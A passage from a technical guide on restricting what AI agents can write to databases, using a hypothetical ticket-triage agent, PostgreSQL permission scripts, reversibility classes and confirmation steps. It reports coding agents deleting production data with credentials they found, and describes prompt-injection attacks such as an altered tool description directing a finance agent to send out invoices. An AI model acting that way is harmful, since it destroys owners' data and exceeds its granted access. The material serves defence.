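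The recoveries are less reassuring than they appear in the table, because Crane and Grigorev both relied on someone at their cloud provider finding a copy that the provider held. Crane's own most recent usable backup was three months old, and Grigorev could see none. Replit's recovery is a better model because Lemkin could perform it himself with a feature that the platform already documented.

These cases apply only partly to an agent like the hypothetical company's ticket triage agent. Coding agents often run arbitrary commands and search through files. A triage agent with one narrow tool can do neither, so it could not have found Crane's token. But it reads text from strangers all day, and such text played no part in any of the four errors.

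### Whether injected text has done this outside a laboratory

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case outside a laboratory in which injected text made a company's own agent encrypt the company's records.

This absence is only modestly reassuring. News coverage of agents and databases is mostly about errors, and a company that had suffered a prompt injection might not recognise it. Unless it had kept the text the agent read, it could easily blame the loss on a model error. Victims of extortion also have reasons to keep quiet.

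There may also be no known victim because few companies yet let an agent both read outsiders' messages and write freely to important tables, or because criminals still find stolen passwords easier to use. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanations are right. The mechanism works in the laboratory, so an owner whose system has the same design can't treat the lack of a known victim as a safeguard.

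### Why publicised cases give no rate

Published incidents are not enough to calculate how often AI agents destroy data, because they include only some of the failures and nobody has published the number of agent runs. For example, Cyera counted 188 cases of damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million runs, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera's count also covers many kinds of harm besides lost databases.

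The number of failures is also unknown, because unusual stories get more publicity. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, partly because the agent appeared to confess. The Railway customer who lost a volume eleven days earlier wrote to a support forum. Large companies may deal with such losses privately, and a developer who wipes a test database has no reason to tell anyone. Both serious and trivial failures therefore go unreported, and it isn't clear whether the public record makes the typical failure look more or less serious than it is.

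For the same reason, this evidence is a poor basis for comparing models. Claude models appear in three of the four accidental deletions, which might reflect how many developers use them for this work. The developer in the Opus 5 case said weaker models had never wiped his database, but he had also given Opus 5 unrestricted access to production.

Incident databases help people find cases, but their entries are no more reliable than the reports behind them. The OECD entry still gives the first version of the PocketOS story, in which the data was lost, and the three reports on Opus 5 rest on one witness's account. Detailed accounts by the people involved are much more useful. Grigorev's is the best of these because he publishes a timeline, admits his own errors and gives a row count after the restore. But he, Crane and Railway were all interested parties. Crane was angry with two suppliers,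 and Railway had a product to defend. Crane and Railway still agree on the main facts of the PocketOS deletion, which are that the token was too broad and that the API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

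## Listing what an agent could destroy and what could be undone

Crane did not know that the token his agent found could delete storage, or Grigorev that his old state file listed the production system. A company can discover such facts in advance by listing what an agent can reach before deciding what to restrict. The most important entry is the worst-case write, the largest set of records that one run of the agent could alter with the rights it holds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses a broader measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential action an agent can complete before another person or system must make an independent decision.

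### Drawing up the list

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, set out a method for assessing the risks of one particular agent. They begin with a diagram of where data flows and a list of what needs protecting, and only then ask how it might come to harm. For an agent that writes to a database, the same approach gives four steps:

1. List every source of text the agent reads, and who can write to each one.
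2. List every write that the agent's tools and credentials permit, whether or not its task needs it.
3. Trace every route from those credentials to the backups.
4. Mark each write by whether anyone can reverse it, who that is, and for how long.

The triage agent reads tickets, which anyone can write, and urgency rules, which the support team writes. A source that is easier to miss is the tool descriptions, which the agent reads to decide how to use each tool, so whoever maintains a tool can also influence the agent. Microsoft describes an attack in which a finance agent uses an outside company's server to check invoices. An update leaves the tool's name unchanged but adds an instruction to its description, directing the agent to collect thirty unpaid invoices and send them with its next request. In some configurations, nobody has to approve the change. This attack steals data, but an attacker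 could use a description to request a destructive write in the same way. Microsoft recommends a documented owner for every third-party server and a review whenever a description changes.

The list of writes should come from the database's record of the account's rights, not from the agent's instructions, which describe only what the company wants. An account can hold rights through a role or because it owns a table. One write can also trigger others. For example, many databases can automatically delete a customer's tickets when someone deletes the customer. As the PocketOS deletion showed, the list must also cover any credential the agent could find in a file. The agent in the MATRA case study works in a folder that contains the production database's password and keys to outside services.

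The owner needs to know whether any of these credentials could delete a backup, shorten how long it is kept, or remove the disk or cloud account that stores it. Some credentials could do this indirectly, for example by creating a new credential that has access to the backups. The list goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool or widens an account's permissions, so those changes should trigger a new review.

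### How large the worst case is

Triage changes only one field, either on one ticket at a time or on about 2,800 tickets in the weekly run. With an account that can update every table, an agent could overwrite 50,000 email addresses in one statement.

Ranking the dangers requires considering whether the data could be rebuilt, as well as how many records are at risk. If the company keeps a year of tickets, the agent could also change about 146,000 priorities, nearly three times the number of email addresses. But the tickets' text would survive, so the company could run the triage again. It could not work out a lost email address from anything else in the database.

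Van hamme and colleagues give an example in which an agent ruins records without any attacker. A developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to help manage an online booking service. The agent has unrestricted access to the production database. The developer asks it to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent writes an update that leaves out the condition that they must be unpaid. The database accepts the statement and cancels paid bookings as well. Customers then receive cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

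The scenario is invented, but the mistake is plausible because the faulty statement does most of what the developer asked. Restoring the old bookings would not recall the notices or reverse the refunds, so the inventory should also record which other programs act on the data in each table.

Van hamme and colleagues score this risk at 6 out of 9, combining a moderate likelihood with a high impact. They rate the impact of accidental database damage as only moderate, which would give a score of 4, but their method assigns each scenario the worst rating across all causes, including attackers. The likelihood is a judgement, since they did not measure how often a model leaves out a condition. Giving the agent a read-only account reduces the score to 3, but the agent could then no longer cancel bookings. An agent that has to write needs narrower write permissions instead.

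### The Rule of Two as a quick screen

A full inventory takes time, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

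If a task needs all three in the same session, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

The triage agent has all three, because it reads strangers' tickets, has access to customer records and updates the database. TrendAI's laboratory agent also had all three, and nobody supervised it. Applying the rule would have flagged both agents before anyone examined their database permissions.

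Meta's rule is less useful for judging the company's improvements. An agent that could change only the priority of the ticket in front of it would still read strangers' text, see private messages and change state. Read literally, the rule would exclude it along with the agent that has access to 50,000 addresses. Meta's examples are more lenient. Its email assistant passes if it can send messages only to trusted recipients, which suggests that a tight enough limit on writes would also count, though Meta doesn't specify how tight.

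Failing the rule is a good reason to hold back a deployment, but a dangerous agent can also pass it. As far as the published accounts show, the PocketOS agent was not reading text from strangers, so it had only two of the properties when it deleted the production data. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving each account only the rights it needs.

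### What a tool's own label is worth

MCP lets a server attach hints to each tool it offers, and these seem to offer a quick way to list an agent's possible writes. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines them. The read-only hint means that the tool changes nothing. For tools that do make changes, the destructive hint separates those that may destroy something from those that only add. If a server leaves both hints out, the program running the agent should assume that the tool can write and can destroy. Even the triage agent's one necessary write counts as destructive, because it replaces a ticket's existing priority.

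The server's author writes these hints, and nothing in the protocol checks them against what the tool does. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers warn in a blog post that a server labelled read-only can still delete a user's files. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a page of the specification, therefore requires programs to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A hint from an unknown server is not evidence that a tool is safe, because a malicious author would label a harmful tool as safe.

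Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a program could use a flag it cannot trust. The maintainers answer that hints from a trusted server can help decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but firm guarantees have to come from controls such as sandboxing. Even an honest author can get a hint wrong; TrendAI found that a supposedly read-only connector could write. A tool that accepts any SQL also carries the same hints whether the agent is looking up one ticket or overwriting a table. The owner should record the hint as a claim and check it against the permissions of the account the tool uses.

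### Sorting writes by whether anyone can undo them

MCP's hints also leave out whether a change can be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five "reversibility classes" to supply this information. The preprint, dated 17 November 2026, comes from Two Much Labs in Singapore, which also publishes software that assigns the classes. The examples below apply the classes to the hypothetical company.

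| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Reading a ticket |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify | Changing a priority after saving the old one |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Changing priorities without saving them, when triage can run again |
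| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Overwriting addresses that an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | Overwriting addresses when no copy exists |

A class describes a tool call in a particular system, because the same statement can fall into different classes depending on what copies exist and who can use them. The software assigns R4 to any call to a tool it does not recognise.

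A write belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever made the change must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log could meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. The cancelled bookings would fail the third as soon as a customer received a notice, even with a perfect copy of the table.

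Requiring the agent to be able to restore the data itself seems to conflict with keeping backups out of its reach. The company can do both by letting the agent read a saved copy but not alter it. It can also accept R3 and have an administrator restore the data, which is often the better choice for something as important as the customer table.

#### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They labelled 333 tools R0 (changes nothing), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). More than half of the 203 tools that change something therefore received the irreversible label. The labels are draft judgements made with AI assistance, and they do not measure what the tools did in use.

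The only review so far gives little reason to rely on the draft labels. Sufi, one of the labels' creators, worked alone and rated 148 of the 150 tools he considered. For 139 of them, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. His ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate of about half does not apply to the whole registry. He agreed with the label on only one of the 31 R1 tools and rated the other 30 as harder to undo, so a company that let its agent act alone on every R1 tool would be relying on labels he mostly judged too lenient.

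Waghmare and Sufi also compared the draft labels with MCP's hints. They could match hints to 481 of the tools, and they converted the hints into classes by a fixed rule. These classes differed from the draft labels for 118 tools, about a quarter, and were higher for 85 and lower for 33. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent proceed where the draft label called for approval, and for 41 the hints called for approval where the label would have let the agent proceed. Ten tools labelled irreversible carried a read-only hint. Because the labels are uncertain, these figures measure disagreement, not how often the hints are wrong. But whether or not the labels are right, no combination of hints can indicate that a change is compensable.

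#### How often the classes would interrupt an agent

Waghmare and Sufi also analyzed 2,158 recorded runs from two sets of agent tests, AgentDojo and tau-squared-bench, without running the agents again. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers counted the calls at which each of several policies would have paused for approval. They also checked whether those pauses covered the harmful action in 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible.

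| Policy | Pauses in 1,209 runs without an attack | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes, keeping track of what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with the old state saved where possible | 1,903 | 29 |

The classes caught 11 more harmful actions than the simple rule of asking before writes, but also caused nine more pauses. All 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a way to leak data. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the classes caught 18 harmful actions, the same number as the simple rule. For someone worried about destructive writes, the replay therefore shows no benefit from using the classes instead of asking before every write.

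Saving the old state removed only one pause from the runs without an attack, even though an agent that can undo a change needs less supervision. The researchers tried it only on additions to files, and only 15 of the 59 recorded additions met their conditions. A database agent that saved old values before each update might avoid many more pauses, but this replay did not test one.

#### What happened when the researchers tried to undo changes

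The recovery experiments are more useful to a database owner because the researchers made real changes and tried to reverse them. In SQLite, a small database that runs inside another program, the tool committed each update before it returned a result, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel. When the researchers had saved the old value, they could restore it with a conditional reverse update, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had since changed the same row, the reverse update matched nothing and left the newer value in place.

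Undoing a change without such a check could destroy other people's work. When the researchers removed a table the agent had created, the database returned to its earlier state, but a row someone had added in the meantime was gone. Restoring a saved copy of a whole file also erased a colleague's later edit in every trial. A method that merged the versions kept the edit if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file for a person to sort out if both changes were on the same line.

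Some documented undo commands were also incomplete. In Git, undoing a commit in the middle of a merge lost the markers that recorded the merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored text from a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi used small invented files and databases in which only one person or program wrote at a time. Their results show ways an undo can fail, but not how often it would fail in a busy system. These results add a question to the fourth step of the inventory: what would the company lose from the time between the mistake and the recovery? At the hypothetical company, restoring last night's copy of the whole database could erase up to a day's work, including about 400 new tickets.

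### The triage agent's finished list

Suppose the hypothetical company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 14 days. Suppose also that the password for the backup storage is in a settings file on the agent's machine, and that the agent can open files. The list of writes would then look like this:

| Write the agent could make | Does the task need it? | Most records in one run | Who could reverse it | For how long |
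|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the priority of tickets it is handling | Yes | 1, or about 2,800 in the weekly run | Support staff, by triaging again | While the ticket text survives |
| Change the priority of any other ticket | No | About 146,000 | Support staff, though they would lose corrections made by hand | While the ticket text survives |
| Overwrite customers' email addresses | No | 50,000 | An administrator, from a backup | 14 days |
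| Delete the backups | No | All 14 copies | Nobody | Not at all |

The 14 days start when the damage occurs, so the last good backup could expire before anyone notices a few hundred plausible but wrong addresses.

The agent could also make the last two writes in one run, overwriting the addresses and deleting the copies needed to restore them. Its worst case is therefore the permanent loss of 50,000 addresses, although the table lists them as restorable by an administrator for two weeks. The easiest improvement is to move the storage password off the agent's machine. Triage never uses the password, and without it the agent could still overwrite the addresses but could no longer delete the copies.

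## Restricting what the agent's database account can write

The triage agent's task needs only one of the writes on its list, setting a ticket's priority, and PostgreSQL makes it practical to grant only that write. Only a new table's owner and superusers (administrators exempt from the database's permission checks) can use the table until someone grants rights to other accounts, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the version 17 manual. The administrator can therefore start the agent's account with no rights and add only what the task needs, which is safer than removing whatever looks dangerous from an existing account.

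### Separate accounts for reading and writing

The coarsest control is to use separate database accounts for reading and writing. An agent that only answers staff questions gets the read-only account, so it cannot change a record through that connection, no matter what text it reads.

The triage agent needs both accounts. If each one comes with a tool that accepts any SQL, separating them achieves little, because a hostile ticket can lead the agent to use the writing tool. The company gets more protection if the agent can search tickets with any SQL query under the reading account but can use the writing account only through a tool that performs one fixed operation. The drawbacks are that the company has a second password to manage and that reading and writing no longer share a transaction, so a ticket might change between the agent reading it and setting its priority.

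PostgreSQL's manual page *GRANT* lists eight rights that an account can hold on a table, including the right to delete rows and the right to truncate, which means emptying the whole table. An administrator can grant all eight with the single word "all", which would let the agent empty the tickets table even though triage never requires it.

### Rights on single columns

An account that can't delete anything can still destroy data by overwriting it, so its right to update needs a limit too. PostgreSQL can restrict updates to named columns. If the agent may update only the priority column, the database rejects any statement that would change an email address or the text of a ticket. Staff would need that text to triage the tickets again if the agent overwrote the priorities.

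2ndQuadrant's *GRANT*, an older copy of the same manual page, warns that if an administrator grants the update right on a whole table and then revokes it for one column, the account can still change that column. The revocation leaves the table-wide grant in place, so the administrator has to grant the right only on the permitted columns from the start. Column rights also break some existing programs, since a program that writes back every field of a row will fail even if only the priority has changed.

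A constraint can control what the agent puts in a column, which column rights can't. It is a rule, stored with the table, that the database checks on every write. For example, a constraint can limit priorities to "low", "normal" and "urgent", so that no account can fill the column with ciphertext. On the customers table, one constraint could require every email address to contain an @ sign, which ciphertext normally lacks, and another could require each address to be unique. The uniqueness constraint would stop a statement that set all 50,000 addresses to one value, but it would also stop a couple who share an email address from both registering. Neither constraint could detect a false address that looks real.

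### Row-level rules

Row-level security adds a condition that a row must meet before an account can see or change it. The company could limit the agent to tickets from the past seven days, which would reduce the priorities at risk from about 146,000 to about 2,800. The administrator can set different conditions for reading and changing rows. If someone turns on row security without writing a condition, the account can't see or change any rows, as Arenadata's *Row security policies* explains.

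According to the PostgreSQL manual, these row rules never apply to superusers or accounts with a special bypass attribute, and they normally don't apply to a table's owner. Arenadata adds that truncation ignores the rules too, so an account with the right to truncate a table could empty it even if the account could see only a few of its rows.

The rules can also hide a failed update. Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database skips existing rows that don't meet the condition. An update aimed only at forbidden rows therefore changes nothing and raises no error, and the agent may then report that it has set a priority when it hasn't. The database tool should return the number of rows changed, and the program should treat zero as a failure.

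### No right to alter tables or add extensions

Only an object's owner or a superuser can alter or drop it. According to Postgres Pro's *Privileges*, nobody can grant this right separately, but members of the owning role inherit it. The agent's account should therefore own no tables and belong to no role that does. The triage agent doesn't need to alter or drop tables, so this doesn't limit its work. An agent that changes the database's structure needs a different account, preferably on a test copy.

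The right to add extensions such as pgcrypto requires a separate check. PostgreSQL's *Trusted Extensions*, an entry in its feature list, describes such extensions as open to "unprivileged users" but omits that those users still need the CREATE privilege on the database. In dbi services' *postgresql 13 trusted extensions*, an ordinary user who can connect but lacks this privilege gets an error when trying to install one. The PostgreSQL 19 manual keeps the requirement for pgcrypto. Version 19 was still a release candidate on 12 November 2026, when the PostgreSQL project released 18.7, its newest stable version.

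The administrator should check that the agent's account doesn't hold this privilege, either directly or through a role. *postgresql trusted extensions for beginners* explains that if the company runs its own server, an administrator can also override an extension's trusted status by editing its control file. Withholding the privilege doesn't help if pgcrypto is already installed, because any account can normally call the extension's functions. The agent could then produce ciphertext, but the column rights and the constraint on priorities would prevent it from storing the result.

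### One operation in place of free SQL

A stored procedure is a small program inside the database that an account can run by name. It allows the tightest restriction here, because the agent can have permission to run the procedure without permission to update any table. The script below creates one for the hypothetical company as a PostgreSQL function. A superuser runs the script once and sets the passwords separately.

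```sql
BEGIN;

-- Only three priorities are valid.
ALTER TABLE support.tickets
  ADD CHECK (priority IN ('low', 'normal', 'urgent'));

-- The reading account can see three columns of one table.
CREATE ROLE triage_reader LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO triage_reader;
GRANT SELECT (id, body, priority) ON support.tickets TO triage_reader;

-- This role owns the procedure. Nobody can log in with it.
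CREATE ROLE priority_setter NOLOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO priority_setter;
GRANT SELECT (id), UPDATE (priority) ON support.tickets TO priority_setter;

-- The writing account can only run the procedure.
CREATE ROLE triage_writer LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO triage_writer;

CREATE FUNCTION support.set_priority(ticket_id bigint, new_priority text)
RETURNS void
LANGUAGE sql STRICT SECURITY DEFINER
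SET search_path = support, pg_temp
AS $body$
  UPDATE support.tickets SET priority = new_priority WHERE id = ticket_id;
$body$;

ALTER FUNCTION support.set_priority(bigint, text) OWNER TO priority_setter;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION support.set_priority(bigint, text) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION support.set_priority(bigint, text) TO triage_writer;

COMMIT;
```

The agent supplies a ticket number and a priority. Because each ticket number is unique, one call changes at most one row. SECURITY DEFINER makes the procedure run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's, so an account with no rights on the tickets table can still set a priority.

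That option is risky if the developer is careless. An attacker who can create objects in the database may be able to give one the same name as something the procedure uses, and the procedure then uses the attacker's version with the owner's rights. CYBERTEC (2019), a PostgreSQL consultancy, describes such an attack in *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* and recommends three precautions. The developer should set a fixed list of places where the procedure looks for objects, with the temporary area last. The administrator should make sure untrusted accounts can't create objects in any schema (a named group of tables and functions), and should withdraw the public right to run the procedure. The script sets the list and withdraws the public right, but the administrator has to check the rest of the database for schemas where untrusted accounts can create objects. The script also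 gives the procedure's owner very few rights, so even a badly written procedure could change only priorities.

The agent's account still has any rights granted to "public", meaning every account, so the administrator should check for these before relying on the script.

| What the account may change | Largest change in one statement or call |
|---|---|
| Any column of any table | All 50,000 email addresses, for example |
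| Any column of the tickets table | The text and priority of about 146,000 tickets |
| The priority column | About 146,000 priorities |
| The priority column, for the past week's tickets | About 2,800 priorities |
| One ticket's priority, through the procedure | One priority |

The procedure makes the agent less flexible. A developer has to write another procedure for each new operation, and the agent can't make a useful change that nobody foresaw. This is a minor drawback for triage, which consists of one operation.

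### Limits on repeated calls

A misled agent can still call the procedure repeatedly with different ticket numbers. At two seconds a call, changing the priority of all 146,000 tickets would take a little over three days. If the writing account's tool accepts arbitrary SQL, the agent could do this much faster, because a single statement can run the procedure once for every ticket number. The tool should therefore offer only the fixed call, and the database should count the calls.

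If the company's 400 daily tickets all arrive within eight working hours, the agent makes about 50 changes an hour. A limit of 60 would leave some room. The administrator can add it with a small table and one extra statement at the start of the procedure:

```sql
CREATE TABLE support.triage_quota (
  hour_start timestamptz PRIMARY KEY,
  used integer NOT NULL CHECK (used <= 60)
);
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON support.triage_quota TO priority_setter;

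-- Add this inside set_priority, before the update:
INSERT INTO support.triage_quota AS q (hour_start, used)
VALUES (date_trunc('hour', now(), 'UTC'), 1)
ON CONFLICT (hour_start) DO UPDATE SET used = q.used + 1;
```

Each call adds one to the current hour's count. The 61st call would break the constraint, so the database cancels it and leaves the priority unchanged.

A more obvious method is to log each change and count the recent entries, but it can fail when several connections write at once. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) explain in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* that, under PostgreSQL's default settings, a check can't see changes that another transaction hasn't committed. Ten connections could each count 59 recent changes and add one more. A single counter row avoids this because each call has to wait until the previous one has finished updating it.

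The limit allows up to 60 wrong priorities an hour, or 120 in quick succession if a run crosses from one clock hour into the next. A misled agent could also use up the allowance and delay triage until the next hour. Staff can repair both kinds of damage, though an outage report marked "low" might wait too long before they do. The company could also make the procedure accept only tickets that have no priority yet. A hostile ticket could then affect only other tickets still waiting for a priority, but the agent could no longer correct its own mistakes.

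An account that updates the table directly also needs a limit on rows per statement. PostgreSQL has no built-in setting for this, but an administrator can write a trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever someone changes a table. After each update, the trigger counts the changed rows and raises an error if there are too many, which cancels the whole statement. The hourly limit is still necessary, because an agent could split a large change into many small statements.

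### Why the limits belong in the database

A company could put the same limits in the program that connects the agent to the database. Anthropic took this approach in the PostgreSQL MCP server it published as a reference implementation for other developers. The server put a wrapper around each query so that a model could inspect a database but not change it. This failed because a query could end the wrapper's protection.

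The server's maintainers deprecated it in July 2025, and the security company Datadog disclosed the flaw in August. A packaged version with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, until early 2026. TrendAI reported the package to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the flaw two days later and then removed the package, but companies that had already downloaded it may still be running it.

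In TrendAI's test, an agent got past the wrapper and copied secret access tokens into a comment that a customer could read. This was possible only because the server's database account had write access. If the account had been read-only, the database would have rejected the write even after the wrapper failed.

Kalumin and Deshpande argue more broadly for putting rules in the database. Companies have long kept many rules in application code, but agents increasingly send SQL straight to the database, and any code they write may last only one task. The database is the one component that applications and agents all share, and the last point where software can reliably stop a bad write.

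They also tested whether models would follow rules that the database did not enforce. They used a sample database of students, instructors and online content, and chose six rules, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. For each rule, they described one insert or update. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each wrote the SQL for it five times without seeing the rules and five times with all six in the prompt, for a total of 60 trials without the rules and 60 with them.

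When the models weren't given the rules, none of their 60 responses contained any check. The models had no way to know about the limit of five advisees, but they also didn't check ordinary rules, such as not using the same ID for two people.

| Response when the prompt stated the rules | Trials out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Added a condition that silently changes nothing if the write would break the rule | 40 |
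| Checked the rule and raised an error if the write would break it | 15 |
| Added no check | 4 |
| Returned nothing | 1 |

More responses included a check when the rules were stated clearly (55 of 60), but the checks varied in quality. The most common kind raises no error when it blocks a write, so a program has to count the changed rows to detect that nothing happened. Only one response used PostgreSQL's general protection against simultaneous writes, which is to run transactions as if they happened one after another and retry any that conflict. Some others locked whole tables, and one locked seven of the database's eight tables to add a single row.

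Kalumin and Deshpande call their test a small probe, and they read the SQL instead of running it under load, so their counts don't show how often a busy system would end up with bad data. The variation is still a good reason not to leave an hourly limit to the model. Even with no attacker, the same prompt produced several strategies, some of which would fail when two agents wrote at once.

They accept that a program between the agents and the database could enforce rules equally well if every write had to pass through it. That condition is easy to break by accident. An agent that finds a database password in a file, as the PocketOS agent found its token, could connect directly. A limit inside the database applies to that connection too, unless the password belongs to an owner or a superuser.

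### Keeping untrusted text away from the write

The controls described so far limit the damage a misled agent can do. A company can also design the agent so that untrusted text has less influence on what it writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The designs vary in how strictly they apply this principle.

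Their "map-reduce" design suits ticket triage. Like TrendAI's split agent, it separates reading from writing, but it also uses a separate model call for each ticket. The call has no tools and may return only one of three words, which ordinary code writes to that ticket. A hostile ticket can still change its own priority, but its text never reaches the call that reads the next ticket. The code makes exactly one write per ticket, so repeated calls are no longer a danger. However, the model can't compare tickets, so it wouldn't detect that forty customers had reported the same outage.

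An agent that answers staff questions by writing SQL is harder to restrict. In the example that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse, the agent writes a query, reads the results, writes Python code to analyse or chart them, and repeats these steps as needed. Anyone who can put text in the database can therefore try to mislead the agent, for example into changing or destroying data. In the safer version, the model writes the query and the analysis code in advance, and only the code handles the results, so text from the database never reaches a model.

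This makes the agent less useful because it can't see the results to check whether they answer the question. If a misspelt product name produces an empty table, the agent passes the empty table on to the user. The user's question can still contain an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend isolating the Python code for this reason, and note that databases have access rights that can restrict the SQL.

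A looser design, "plan-then-execute", lets the model see the results of its actions but fixes the list of actions beforehand. In the paper's calendar example, hostile text in an appointment can't add a new action, but it can rewrite an email that the agent already planned to send. The same weakness would be serious if a database agent's plan included a step that could run any SQL, because hostile text could change the statement. A plan limits destructive writes only if each step is narrow, like the call to set one priority.

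Summers and colleagues object that such patterns restrict agents to queries that developers predicted. They propose data flow control, in which an agent may write any query and the database checks which rows contribute to the result. Their prototype, FlowGuard, does this by rewriting each query before it runs. To prevent prompt injection, every table gets a column that marks whether each row has passed a safety check. New text from users or agents starts unchecked, and FlowGuard removes any result that draws on an unchecked row.

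This policy would suit an agent that reports on sales and doesn't need customers' messages. It wouldn't work for triage, because every new ticket starts as unchecked and the agent would have nothing to read. Someone could mark tickets as safe after an automatic scan, but the agent could then read any unsafe ticket the scan missed.

FlowGuard's rules for updates are more useful to the triage agent. A rule can compare a row's old and new values and block changes the company doesn't allow, such as moving a user account to "verified" from any status except "created". The prototype handles only sequences that never return to an earlier state, so it couldn't cover a ticket that a customer may close and reopen. An administrator can already enforce such rules with triggers, though Summers and colleagues consider triggers too cumbersome and hard to reason about.

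In early tests with one policy, FlowGuard's extra checking added almost no time to most of the standard benchmark queries. The tests did not cover hundreds of policies at once, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to track text that passes through several queries before it reaches a model.

### Agents whose job is a bulk change

The hypothetical company's weekly run doesn't fit within these limits. At 60 changes an hour, updating 2,800 tickets would take almost 47 hours, even if no new tickets arrived. Raising the everyday agent's limit to 2,800 would solve this, but a hostile ticket could then cause that many changes on any day.

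A separate account for the weekly run is safer. It could update only the priority column of the past seven days' tickets, with a limit of 3,000 rows per statement, and the administrator could let it log in only during the run. If a week brought more than 3,000 tickets, the run would fail, and somebody would have to check the number and raise the limit. If a separate model call read each ticket, as in the map-reduce design, a hostile ticket could change only its own priority. A mistake in the new urgency rules could still mislabel all 2,800 tickets without exceeding any limit.

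Narrow rights help even less when the records at risk are the ones the agent has to change. An agent that corrects the format of all 50,000 email addresses must be able to overwrite all 50,000. Column rights would protect the customers' names, and constraints would reject duplicates and ciphertext, but neither would stop the agent from replacing an address with a plausible wrong one. Before such a run commits, a person or a separate check has to approve the proposed changes, and the company needs a copy of the old addresses that the agent can't alter.

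## Asking for confirmation before a bulk write

An agent that reformats 50,000 email addresses needs permission to overwrite all of them, so the company's last chance to stop a bad run is just before the changes take effect. A confirmation step pauses the agent at that point until a person or an automatic reviewer approves the proposed write. People approve dangerous requests surprisingly often, so the number of requests they get and the information in each one matter.

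### Running the write and then cancelling it

A database can show what a statement would do by running it and then cancelling it. In a dry run, the tool executes the statement inside a transaction, records what changed and rolls back. Suppose the hypothetical company's support team decides on Monday 12 October that every ticket reporting a failed payment is urgent. The agent proposes an update for the past seven days' tickets, and the tool tries it out:

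```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';  -- give up if another program holds the rows

-- The agent proposes this statement; the tool adds the RETURNING line.
UPDATE support.tickets
SET priority = CASE WHEN body ILIKE '%payment failed%'
                    THEN 'urgent' ELSE priority END
WHERE created_at >= '2026-10-05' AND created_at < '2026-10-12'
RETURNING id, old.priority AS before, new.priority AS after;

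ROLLBACK;
```

The RETURNING line gives each ticket's old and new priority. It needs PostgreSQL 18 or later, but with an older version the tool can read the old values first. The full procedure has six steps:

1. The tool opens a transaction and runs the proposed statement.
2. It counts the affected rows and saves the values before and after the change.
3. It rolls back.
4. It sends the reviewer the exact statement, the count and a sample of the values.
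5. If the reviewer approves, the tool runs the same statement in a new transaction.
6. It compares the result with the dry run and commits only if they match. If they differ, it rolls back and asks again.

The tool rolls back the transaction before asking for confirmation because an open transaction locks the rows it has changed. If it stayed open until the reviewer responded, anyone else who tried to update one of those 2,800 tickets would have to wait.

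The comparison in step 6 is necessary because the same statement can have a different effect later. If the agent had written "the past seven days" instead of fixed dates, the statement would select different tickets on Tuesday than on Monday. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if anything about it changes.

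The row count makes some mistakes obvious immediately. If the agent had left out the dates, the count would be about 146,000 instead of 2,800. But PostgreSQL also counts rows whose value stays the same, so the tool should report how many tickets moved from each priority to another.

A small sample can miss a fault that affects few rows. If 1% of the new values were wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Checks that cover every row, such as the constraints on email addresses, don't depend on which rows are sampled.

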